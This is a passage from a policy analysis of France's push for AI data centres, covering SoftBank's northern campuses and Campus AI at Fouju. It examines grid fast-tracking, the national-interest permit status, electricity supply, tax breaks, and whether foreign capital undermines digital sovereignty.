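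The fast track puts favoured sites ahead of projects still waiting for a connection offer, because RTE must treat those sites' capacity as taken when it answers them. Projects with a signed offer keep their place. The regulator supports reserving capacity for a site before its developer is known, on the grounds that this prevents speculation. This is a sensible safeguard against small speculators, but it did not stop Fluidstack from tying up Bosquel's gigawatt for about a year. The payments and the permit deadline offer better protection, provided the state does not keep extending the reservation.

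### Projects of major national interest

The other shortcut is a legal status, the "project of major national interest", which the Green Industry Act of 2023 created for factories. Article 35 of the law of 26 May 2026 on simplifying business extended it to data centres. The bill had 28 articles when the government introduced it in April 2024. Parliament passed 84, and the Constitutional Council struck down 23 of them entirely (CNGTC, 2026), but the data-centre article survived.

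The government grants the status by decree, project by project. It then has three main effects:

- The state, instead of the local authority, can amend the local development plan so that the project complies with it.
- The state can issue the building permit itself, although Business France specifies that the local government must agree.
- The project can get a faster or higher-priority grid connection.

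Government documents conflict on a fourth effect of the status, which concerns protected species. A developer whose building would harm one needs an exemption, and must show an "overriding reason of major public interest" to get it. The Choose France press kit lists recognition of this interest among the advantages of the status. But the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026* (2026), a guide to the final text, specifies that data centres do not get the recognition through the status. The ministry is more likely to be right, since part of the press kit still describes the bill. A developer who finds a bird like Fouju's corn bunting on its land would therefore have to make the case separately. Article 36 of the law may offer another way, because it allows the same recognition for any project that the state has formally declared to be in the general interest.

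The conditions for the status leave the government a lot of discretion. A project must be particularly important for the ecological transition or national sovereignty, given its purpose and scale, including its investment and jobs. Data centres bring a lot of investment but few jobs. In a separate bill, the Sénat proposed a test specifically for data centres, based on investment, installed power and support for competitive domestic companies, without mentioning jobs. Under that test, SoftBank's majority control at Bosquel would matter less than how much work SoftBank gave to Sesterce and Schneider Electric.

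The law also lets the authorities refuse a building permit for a data centre in an area short of water. Another article would save land by allowing buildings taller than the local plan permits, but it can't take effect until the government issues a further decree.

It is unclear whether any data centre has the status yet, since SoftBank's reported "fast-track" approval in November may refer to the grid procedure instead.

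The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net drafted an amendment to delete the data-centre article, objecting that it is poorly targeted and sets no limit on how many data centres could benefit (*Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique*, 2025). In April 2025, the left-wing deputy Anne Stambach-Terrenoir supported abolishing the status (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 30 avril 2025*, 2025). The special committee's rapporteur, Stéphane Travert, had already opposed the amendment because the planned network of data centres was meant to rely on this status. The industry minister, Marc Ferracci, also opposed it.

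In February 2026, senators considered a bill that would instead have regulated where data centres go, how much water they use and what happens to their waste heat. According to the Sénat (2026), its economic affairs committee rejected the bill because European and French rules already covered most of these points. The rapporteur, Patrick Chaize, preferred to finish the laws already in progress, including the one extending the national-interest status. His argument is reasonable for waste heat and water, which existing rules address, but weaker for location, because the new status makes it easier to override a local plan without putting a national one in its place. EGE's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a student report from a business-intelligence school in Paris, also says that the status speeds up procedures but gives local officials less control.

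Developers want further changes to the permit rules. Data centres fall under France's rules for environmentally hazardous sites because of their backup generators and fuel. Companies used to apply in stages as they added generators, but officials now assess the finished campus from the start. The working group wants to return to the staged system and have a single judge screen out abusive legal challenges before a full hearing. It also proposes that data centres with the national-interest status qualify for the same waivers from environmental studies that RTE can request for important grid works. The waivers would probably cause the most conflict, since residents rely on those studies to learn how a campus will affect their surroundings.

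### Whether France has enough electricity

SoftBank's first phase would be a very large new customer for the French power system. If all 3.1 GW ran at full capacity for the 8,760 hours in a year, it would use:

3.1 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 27 TWh

The total would be about 19 TWh at an average load of 70%, which is more realistic for a campus with spare capacity and changing demand. The comparisons below use rounded national figures. The reactor is like EDF's newest, at Flamanville, with about 1.6 GW of capacity running 85% of the time.

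| Comparison | At full capacity | At 70% load |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly electricity use | 27 TWh | 19 TWh |
| Share of France's yearly exports (about 90 TWh) | 30% | 21% |
| Share of France's yearly consumption (about 450 TWh) | 6% | 4% |
| Multiple of all French data centres' use in 2024 (4.3 TWh) | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Number of modern reactors (about 12 TWh a year each) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

French data centres used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to the ecology ministry's statistics service (SDES, *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024*, 2026). Their consumption had grown by 31% in six years. SoftBank's three campuses would multiply it several times over in about six years.

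France can supply the electricity these data centres need. In its December 2025 forecast, RTE described low-carbon electricity as abundant, ruled out conflicts between the sectors that want to electrify, and even wrote of "overcapacity". The working group quotes this forecast approvingly because the government had asked it for measures to create the "demand shock" that France's energy system needs. Reactors and wind farms are expensive to keep if too few people buy their power, so the state also benefits from supplying SoftBank.

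The surplus has limits, though. At a 70% load, 90 TWh would supply:

90 TWh ÷ (8.76 × 0.7) ≈ 14.7 GW of data centres

France's electricity surplus is almost five times the size of SoftBank's first phase, but well below the nearly 21 GW that data-centre developers had reserved by October 2026. If they built everything, France would use all the electricity it now exports and need more, even before factories, cars and heating switched to electricity. That is unlikely because many of these projects will never open, but the government still cannot count the same surplus towards every new pledge.

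Exports are also a yearly total, and France has much less power to spare on a cold January evening, when a data centre would still need it. EDF and other producers already sell the surplus abroad, so electricity for SoftBank would partly replace sales to neighbouring countries.

New reactors will come too late for the first phase. EDF has been aiming to start up the first of its next generation, at Penly in Normandy, in 2038, seven years after SoftBank's deadline. Until then, extra supply would have to come from existing reactors running more of the time and from new wind and solar farms. The government expects total output to grow by about 2% a year, which is over 10 TWh on a base of more than 500 TWh. Two or three years of such growth would cover SoftBank's first phase.

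RTE's reassurance is about national supply, but the hardest constraint is often the connection at a particular site. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports The Shift Project's warning that data-centre reservations are starting to compete with factories that want to give up fossil fuels. This can happen despite a large national surplus, because a factory in Dunkirk cannot use power that the local substation lacks the capacity to deliver. Chang reports that officials and investors warned in June of delays from grid limits and permits rather than from a shortage of electricity.

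### The discount on electricity

The clearest subsidy appears on the power bill. Data centres that meet environmental criteria pay a reduced electricity tax of €10 per megawatt-hour, and some of those on RTE's grid also get a discount on the charge for using it. The industry wants the tax cut to €3, the rate for other activities that depend heavily on electricity. For SoftBank's first phase, this would be worth:

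19 to 27 million MWh × €7 ≈ €130 million to €190 million a year

That is small compared with €45 billion of construction, but over 20 years it could come to more than €3 billion. The working group argues that French data centres pay more than their European competitors in other taxes, such as property tax. If so, a lower electricity tax would partly offset the difference. It would also shift money from the national budget to the companies while towns kept their property tax, so mayors and the finance ministry may see it differently.

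Fast-track developers pay for their grid connection and for early access to full power, so Ruffin's complaint that developers get these advantages for nothing in return is only partly true of the grid. He has a stronger case on tax and the national-interest status, because neither requires developers to reserve computing capacity for French users.

### Objections in the north

Opposition in Hauts-de-France has so far been less detailed than at Fouju, where residents have been through a full public consultation. The consultation at Bosquel was still being set up in September. The arguments at Bosquel, Dunkirk and the two sites near Valenciennes will probably be over the same issues of power, water, land, housing and jobs.

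Existing industry has more reason to worry about the power supply than residents, who may fear blackouts. The Escaudain and Bouchain sites would together draw about 1.1 GW in one group of towns, and Loon-Plage would sit in an industrial zone whose grid RTE is already rebuilding. SoftBank says it chose sites where capacity was available, including Bosquel, where it has secured 1 GW. That should reassure people in the Somme more than factory owners in Dunkirk, where SoftBank has not published how much capacity it has secured.

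The amount of water a data centre campus needs depends mostly on how it cools its chips. The association Data for Good estimates that a planned 400 MW data centre at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, could need as much water a year as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance*). The Bouchain campus would have the same electrical capacity. Yet La Porte du Hainaut, the local authority for both Bouchain and Escaudain, limits the larger Escaudain campus to about as much water as 40 flats use. The two figures differ by a factor of thousands, perhaps partly because the Bordeaux estimate includes water used to produce the electricity. The authority's limit is a good response to concerns about water use because residents can check it against a meter. The consultation in Bosquel gives residents there a chance to ask SoftBank for the same kind of limit.

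The objection that data centres take farmland applies mainly to new business parks, since Bouchain and Escaudain reuse industrial land. France limits how much natural and agricultural land each region may build on, and aims for zero net loss by 2050. Projects of major national interest can count against a national allowance instead of the region's quota, but that allowance was already 97% full in August, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Instruction interministérielle du 11 août 2026* (2026). Ministers told prefects to identify late or abandoned projects that could be removed from the national list. A data centre that doesn't get a place on the list counts against the region's quota, leaving less land for homes or workshops.

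Construction will put more pressure on housing than the finished campuses will. SoftBank forecasts about 8,600 construction jobs at its three sites, nearly ten times the number of permanent ones. Many of these workers will need housing for a few years, especially around Dunkirk, because EDF also plans to build two reactors at nearby Gravelines. Spreading the work between 2028 and 2031 would ease the pressure, as would using Schneider Electric's prefabricated power modules, which workers could assemble in a permanent factory rather than on site.

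SoftBank's three campuses would employ only about 900 people. Supporters in the region point to the two Dunkirk factories, orders for local suppliers and new uses for old industrial land. For a small council, the tax revenue may matter more than these, as it does at Fouju. But a neighbouring village can get the noise and power lines without the same share of the tax, and a few hundred jobs give people there little reason to welcome a campus.

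## The criticism that the strategy relies on foreign capital

The complaint that France's AI strategy runs on foreign money combines three claims. The first is that Macron doesn't control the money, so it may never come. The Next Web described his G7 pitch as "built on other people's billions", and Bloomberg called the funding "fickle". The second is that profits and ownership will go abroad even if companies build everything they promised. Left-wing members of parliament often argue this, as Saint-Martin did over Campus AI. The third is that the sites will run on American chips and cloud services, so France will stay dependent whoever owns the buildings. Bloomberg describes this as likely, and Mélenchon wants a "digital decolonisation" from the United States.

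Much of the evidence comes from a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, which heard 112 people between February and July 2026. Its rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, obtained figures from the grid operator RTE on who had reserved capacity for data centres. Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, concludes that most of the benefit will go to the "hyperscalers", the American cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She is a critic of the policy and her political group requested the inquiry, but some of her figures support the government.

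### Whether the money will come

Critics are right that Macron cannot make SoftBank build anything, but the same is true of almost any private investor, including a French one. Fluidstack left because it had bigger contracts in the United States, and a French developer that lost its tenant would also have had to stop. However, a global investor such as SoftBank, which can slow down at Dunkirk and carry on in Ohio, has more alternatives than a company whose land, staff and customers are mostly in France.

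The government's best reply is that nobody in France has offered comparable sums. Chatelain's own summary of the inquiry partly supports this. It describes Europe's capital market as fragmented, with funding above €100 million hard to raise, and lists French software companies such as Criteo, Dataiku and Talend among those that listed in America, moved their head office or sold themselves to foreign groups. But she was writing about young technology companies. A data centre developer with a reliable tenant can borrow against the rent, and the French firm Ardian is already backing one project of up to €5 billion.

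### What French and European money could build

France has domestic alternatives to foreign capital, but they are small. Mistral has raised $830 million (about €0.7 billion) to finance chips. The telecoms group Orange has a €3 billion venture with Morrison, an infrastructure investor from New Zealand, so even this money is partly foreign. The state has put more than €2.5 billion into AI through its France 2030 plan. French companies presented €14.9 billion of new investment at their own Choose France summit on 23 November 2026.

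The table converts these sums into data-centre capacity, using Nebius's €33 billion per gigawatt for a site with chips and SoftBank's €14.5 billion per gigawatt for a site without them. The difference, about €19 billion per gigawatt, is a rough estimate of the cost of the chips.

| Source of money | Amount | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's chip financing | €0.7 billion | chips for about 40 MW |
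| France 2030, AI spending so far | €2.5 billion | about 75 MW with chips |
| Orange and Morrison | €3 billion | about 90 MW with chips, or 200 MW without |
| New projects at the French companies' summit | €14.9 billion | about 450 MW with chips, or 1 GW without |
| SoftBank's first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW without chips |

The table makes the French contribution look larger than it is, because France 2030's money also pays for research and training, and the November summit covered French industry as a whole. The summit's €14.9 billion was spread over 81 new projects, an average of about €180 million each, compared with an average of €1.3 billion at Versailles in June. The other €27.6 billion that companies presented in November was for projects they had already announced. Even if all the money in the first four rows went into data centres, the total of about €21 billion would be less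 than half of SoftBank's first phase.

European public money could add to this. The AION bid is for one of the AI "gigafactories" that the European Union wants to support, but it could fail, and even a winning bid would need private investors and customers. Without foreign capital, France would probably get a few hundred megawatts of AI computing over the next few years instead of several gigawatts. Whether that would be a loss depends on who would have used the additional capacity.

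The French state's own demand is tiny by comparison. According to Chatelain's summary, public bodies ordered €84 million of commercial cloud services through the state's main purchasing contract in 2025, four times as much as in 2022. At the price in Nebius's recent contracts, about €17 million a year per megawatt, €84 million would rent about 5 MW. Ministries keep most of their data on their own machines, so the figure understates their use, but their total demand would not fill a gigawatt campus. A French programme on SoftBank's scale would have to find most of its customers among private companies, many of them abroad.

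### Where the profits would go

Chatelain divides the economic activity around a data centre into parts and examines where the value of each ends up. The value of construction, maintenance and electricity stays mostly in France. Chips add almost nothing to the French economy because, she writes, developers buy all of them from Nvidia. The investment funds behind many projects typically charge an annual fee of 2% of the money invested and keep 20% of the profits. The largest part is the sale of computing, and that income goes to the company that sells it, wherever the machines are.

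She then compares three cases. If an American cloud company serves French users from abroad, France gets none of the value. If the same company serves them from a data centre in France, France gets the value from construction, operation and electricity sales, but most of the value still leaves the European Union. Most of the value stays in Europe only if a European company sells the service, runs its own or open models, and has at least some European funding.

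A rough yearly budget for SoftBank's first phase gives an idea of the proportions. It assumes the chips last five years, a 20-year loan at 6% finances the buildings, and electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour. It leaves out staff, other running costs and interest on the chips.

| Item | Cost per year | Share | Who would receive most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computers | €11.6 billion | 68% | Nvidia or a competitor, and its suppliers |
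| Buildings | €3.9 billion | 23% | lenders and owners, who first pay the builders |
| Electricity, at full load | €1.6 billion | 9% | EDF or another producer, and the grid |

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave the inquiry a similar figure for electricity, about 10% of the total cost of turning power into AI output. Anything customers pay above these costs is profit for the seller of the computing. At Nebius's recent prices, which may well fall, that profit would exceed all three costs combined. The second claim is therefore largely right about the running income of the campuses.

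The criticism is less convincing about construction. SoftBank would spend its €45 billion mainly on buildings and electrical equipment, and much of that work has to be done on site. Schneider Electric expects to supply all the electrical equipment, and EDF would gain a tenant at Bouchain and probably a large customer. Selling more electricity also helps pay for a grid that France has to maintain anyway. Chatelain accepts this benefit only if the new customers pay the full grid tariff and don't require more new lines than their payments cover. Some data centres get a discount on grid charges, which undermines the first condition.

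Tax revenue would be useful but modest. At the reduced rate of €10 per megawatt-hour, SoftBank's first phase would pay €190 million to €270 million a year in electricity tax, on top of local property taxes. Profits tax is harder to predict because it depends on where the company books its profits. The inquiry found that the big American technology companies pay very little profits tax in France, which it attributed partly to the role of Ireland and Luxembourg.

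Supporters also point to jobs. According to the introduction to a data-centre bill in the Sénat, the industry accounts for about 50,000 direct and indirect jobs in France. A recruitment specialist at Randstad estimates that new sites create about 30 operating jobs per 100 MW. Chatelain uses this estimate to argue that companies promise too many jobs, but SoftBank's forecast of 900 jobs for 3.1 GW is almost exactly the same rate, so its promise is small but believable. Data4's promise of 2,400 jobs at Escaudain deserves more scepticism.

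### What each side means by sovereignty

Almost every French politician now favours digital sovereignty. Kloetzli (2026) notes in *Data centers en France* that Mélenchon, Jordan Bardella of the National Rally and Édouard Philippe all call for it, although they disagree about most other things. Lescure, the economy minister, told the Senate in June that sovereignty would be an essential issue for the country in the coming years. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, promised to make it the guiding principle of her work and argued that France cannot stop AI and has to master it.

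The government's argument for foreign-owned data centres is stronger than its critics usually allow. Computers in France, unlike those in Virginia, are subject to French inspectors, courts and taxes. European AI companies also need somewhere to run their models. The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) estimates that data centres abroad account for 60% of the electricity consumption behind French digital use. France also started late. A speaker at one of the inquiry's hearings, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, pointed out that France's installed capacity had only overtaken that of the Netherlands, which has about a quarter of its population, at the end of 2025.

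Chatelain agrees with part of this. She says a location in France is necessary but not sufficient for control over data, because some foreign laws apply to companies wherever they operate. An American cloud company has to answer requests from American authorities even when its servers are in France.

Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, gives the most practical definition of sovereignty. He told Kloetzli that it means controlling one's dependencies, especially the most critical or least acceptable ones, rather than living in isolation. He considers it unrealistic to nationalise all the infrastructure, particularly as AI spreads. His claim that France depends totally on non-European companies for data storage is overstated. Chatelain found that ministries host most of their data themselves, and that French suppliers provide 69% of the applications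 whose failure could endanger public order or lives.

Under Nocetti's definition, a data centre may reduce one dependence and leave others unchanged. Asking who controls each part is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole site is "sovereign".

### Who controls each layer

| Layer | SoftBank's three sites | Campus AI at Fouju |
|---|---|---|
| Land | EDF at Bouchain, the port at Dunkirk, a local business park at Bosquel | bought from the local authority, for resale to data-centre developers |
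| Power | French producers and RTE | French producers and RTE |
| Building | SoftBank, with Sesterce as minority partner at Bosquel | MGX controls the venture; Khazna, also Emirati, is the likely first operator |
| Chips | no supplier named, probably American | Nvidia |
| Cloud service | unknown; Sesterce could provide it at Bosquel | Mistral for its own share, otherwise unknown |
| AI models | the tenants' choice | Mistral's on its own share, otherwise unknown |
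| Customers | none announced by August 2026 | Mistral for up to 200 MW, otherwise unknown |
| Law | French and European, plus the law of the tenant's home country | the same |

France's position is strongest on land and power. The state and local authorities choose the sites, EDF and the ports own some of the land, and no foreign government can cut off the electricity. But this influence is greatest before the contracts are signed. Once a campus has its permit, grid connection and a long lease, the authorities can regulate it like any other business but cannot easily decide whom it serves.

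The inquiry established that MGX controls Campus AI, which the venture's own documents had left unclear. Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral hold minority stakes. Campus AI will sell plots to developers, who will probably own the computing equipment and choose their own customers. Khazna, the developer expected to build the first phase, is Emirati, like MGX. Bpifrance, a French public bank, would therefore have at most indirect influence over who uses the computers, since it holds only a minority stake in the company that prepares the land.

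Foreign ownership of a data centre matters less than it first appears, because the customer can choose the equipment inside. At Eybens, near Grenoble, DataOne builds and maintains the site, but its customer, the Emirati company Core42, brings its own chips. DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told the inquiry that he could suggest European suppliers but that the customer remained free to choose. A French landlord at Dunkirk would be in the same position, so replacing SoftBank with a French company would keep more of the rent in France without changing what runs in the data centre.

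Both projects depend on foreign suppliers for chips, as Mistral does, and so would a French-owned campus. Hiver (2026), in *On ne sera jamais 100% indépendants*, adds that the materials in a data centre travel around the world before they reach it. A strict moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres would therefore stop every AI campus in France, whoever owned it. If the United States restricted new exports, chips already installed would keep working, which gives France some time it would not have if it rented computing from abroad.

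Dependence is mostly a question of who provides the cloud services and AI models and who the customers are, and both projects have yet to fill most of these roles. Chatelain expects the hyperscalers to fill them because developers sell to the highest bidder and few other companies can sign contracts worth tens of billions. The American operator Digital Realty earns 60% of its French revenue from non-European companies. In Marseille, where cables from Africa, the Middle East and Asia come ashore, foreign customers make up 60% to 70% of the total. Kloetzli cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028.

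Campus AI has a better claim than SoftBank's data centres to serve European users because Mistral has reserved part of the first phase. For the rest of the campus, the inquiry found no binding commitment to European customers apart from a partnership with the École Polytechnique. Bpifrance listed MGX's "excellent access" to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among its reasons for partnering with MGX. That reason makes sense for a bank that wants to fill the campus, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise of sovereignty. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

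Mistral's own independence isn't guaranteed either. Chatelain notes that its shareholder agreements would not rule out a takeover by a non-European group. Such a takeover could bring the one clearly French layer of Campus AI under non-European ownership, even if the computers stayed where they are.

The legal risk of foreign capital depends partly on the investor's nationality. SoftBank is Japanese and MGX is Emirati, so an order from Washington would not bind them as directly as it binds Amazon. American influence would come through the chips, the software and any American tenant. The inquiry's example of the danger is Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services and payment cards after the United States sanctioned him. More servers in France would not have helped him, because the companies that cut him off were American.

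The third claim is therefore the strongest of the three, but foreign capital is not the main cause of the problem. A French-owned campus rented to Microsoft would leave France more dependent on the United States than an Emirati-owned one rented to Mistral.

### The Shift Project and the 9% figure

On 26 November 2026, The Shift Project published an update to its work on data centres. It found that French companies hold only 9% of the grid capacity reserved for data centres, a finding Breizh-Info used as its headline. Total reserved capacity had reached nearly 21 GW in October. The 9% figure, which appears to confirm foreign control, depends heavily on which companies are counted.

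The same 9% appears in the inquiry's report four months earlier, which explains how RTE counts. A developer reserves capacity by signing a technical and financial proposal and starting to pay for studies. RTE had 14.9 GW of such reservations for data centres when it supplied its figures in the first half of 2026. It sorted them by type of company and nationality, in megawatts:

| Developer | French | Other EU | American | Other non-European | Total |
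|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre companies | 1,259 | 125 | 1,340 | 1,144 | 3,868 |
| Energy companies | 1,899 | – | – | – | 1,899 |
| Hyperscalers | – | – | 1,980 | – | 1,980 |
| Property and logistics developers | 3,300 | 310 | 880 | 1,930 | 6,420 |
| International investors | 125 | 50 | – | 580 | 755 |
| Total | 6,583 | 485 | 4,200 | 3,654 | 14,922 |
| Share of total | 44% | 3% | 28% | 24% | 100% |

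The 9% covers only French companies that specialise in data centres. French companies of all kinds held 44%, and non-European ones about 53%. The Shift Project's figure probably has the same restriction, since the similarity would otherwise be a surprising coincidence. Kloetzli's statement that non-European companies hold more than 90% is wrong on these numbers. Kloetzli seems to have counted every company outside the 9% as foreign.

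The 44% share overstates the French position, because more than three-quarters of it belongs to energy companies and property developers, which mostly prepare sites for others. At Bouchain, for example, the French company EDF owned the land and a Japanese company was chosen to use it. Neither percentage shows who will run the computers, and Chatelain warns against inferring the users' nationality from the developers'.

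The table also seems to predate SoftBank's reservation at Bosquel. It lists 2.9 GW for all of Hauts-de-France, and three other departments account for nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for the Somme, where Bosquel is located. Adding Bosquel's gigawatt would raise the non-European share to about 56%, and the rest of SoftBank's plan could raise it further.

Most of the reserved capacity is also a long way from being built. Eight data centres were connected directly to RTE's grid at the time, with 612 MW between them. Another seven projects, totalling 1.2 GW, had signed the full connection agreement. Three of those seven belonged to non-European data-centre companies, two to French ones and two to property or logistics companies. The projects closest to construction were therefore more evenly split than one would expect from the 9%.

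### How much electricity data centres could use

The Shift Project's main concern is electricity rather than ownership. In its high projection, data centres in France would use 80 TWh in 2035 and about 120 TWh in 2050 (Breizh-Info gives a more exact 117 TWh). The 2050 figure is about 27 times the 4.3 TWh they used in 2024. The projection assumes that developers build most of the projects that now have a right to connect to RTE's grid.

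The assumption is demanding. If the projection rests on the 21 GW reserved in October, the sites would have to be built in full and run at nearly two-thirds of their capacity on average:

117 TWh ÷ (21 GW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 64%

Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites RTE figures for eight data centres connected since 2016, which had contracts for 800 MW but were drawing only 120 MW, or 15%. At that rate, 21 GW would use about 28 TWh a year. This is within RTE's forecast, which Chatelain gives as 21 to 32 TWh in 2035 and around 50 TWh in 2050.

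Ordinary data centres fill up slowly, but owners of expensive AI chips lose money whenever the chips stand idle, so the new campuses should use much more of their capacity than the old ones. Many of the new campuses, however, will never open. In May 2026 the industry association France Datacenter, in its *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), expected only about 2.3 GW of installed capacity in France by 2030, with 35% to 40% of it for AI. SoftBank's first phase alone is bigger than that. Either the association was too cautious or much of what companies promised in June will arrive late.

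The Shift Project's figure of 120 TWh is a high scenario rather than a forecast. More importantly, the think tank says that switching transport, heating and industry from oil and gas to electricity could use up today's surplus by 2035. It expects little conflict between users before then unless renewable energy grows more slowly than planned. It finds that, by 2050, current trends would leave France short of electricity without a very large and successful programme of new reactors or renewables.

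80 TWh is twice what all French transport would use in 2035 once electrified, and 120 TWh is more than all of French industry would use in 2050. Pauline Denis, the note's main author, also points out that electricity exports earn money and cut emissions abroad when they replace power from fossil fuels.

The climate effect of using this electricity in France instead of exporting it depends on what a French data centre replaces. By Chatelain's figures, French electricity causes 22 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, against an EU average of 179, so moving computing to France from a country with dirtier power would cut emissions. But if the computing is additional, it uses clean power that France could have exported, and a gas or coal plant elsewhere may have to make up the difference. Because most of the tenants are unknown, neither the government nor its critics can know in advance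 how much of the computing will be additional.

### Whether data centres crowd out factories

The Shift Project's warning about competition with factories for electricity, reported by LeMagIT, is more immediate. A steelworks installing an electric furnace has to be near its port, suppliers and workers, whereas an AI campus can go almost anywhere with power and fibre. If both need the last few hundred megawatts at Dunkirk, there is a good case for supplying the steelworks first.

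Industry has been slow to use the grid capacity it has reserved, however. In February 2025, before most of the data-centre rush, RTE (2025) reported that industrial projects held rights to twice as much power as French industry was drawing from its grid. Many of these projects were making little progress because of the weak economy, higher electricity prices and uncertainty over hydrogen subsidies. Data centres did not cause those problems, and cancelling SoftBank's campuses would not solve them. Crowding out is a real risk in a few congested areas, above all Dunkirk, but for now it does little to explain why French industry as a whole has been slow to electrify.

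A further danger is that data centres could burn gas on site if the grid cannot keep up. Some operators in the United States already do this to avoid waiting for a connection, and several Irish data centres had gas supply contracts in 2025. No French data centre runs directly on gas, and The Shift Project knows of no public plan for one. A developer who came to France for low-carbon power would have little reason to burn gas.

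### Conditions on foreign investors

The state has so far asked for very little in return for its help. By Chatelain's count, the data-centre task force was supporting 57 companies, half of them non-European, including 14 American ones. She found that the task force did not rank projects by who would own or use them. Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, had wanted to reserve the status of "project of major national interest" for European companies. Parliament left it open to everyone, which Chatelain attributes to lobbying by the big technology companies.

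This is a better target for criticism than foreign capital itself. If the government justifies faster permits and grid connections by sovereignty, it can reasonably ask what each project contributes to sovereignty. A rule based on the owner's nationality would be blunt, because it would favour a French property company that planned to let its whole building to Amazon. A condition on use would be more precise, and could require a developer to offer a share of its capacity to European companies, universities or public bodies first.

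The state could still ask for this in some contracts that are not yet final. EDF and SoftBank will sign the final lease at Bouchain only after the permits are granted, and Campus AI has a second site to develop. A developer may find it harder to borrow if the conditions prevent it from letting its whole building to one large tenant. SoftBank could also threaten to build elsewhere, although it would have trouble finding another gigawatt of low-carbon power as quickly.

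The harder problem is finding customers for the reserved capacity. A tenth of SoftBank's first phase would be 310 MW, more than Mistral has secured at Fouju. At the price in Nebius's recent contracts, renting that much computing would cost about €5.3 billion a year, more than twice what France 2030 has spent on AI so far. Unless European companies were willing to pay about that much, the reserved halls would stand empty or be rented to the American tenants that the reservation was meant to exclude.
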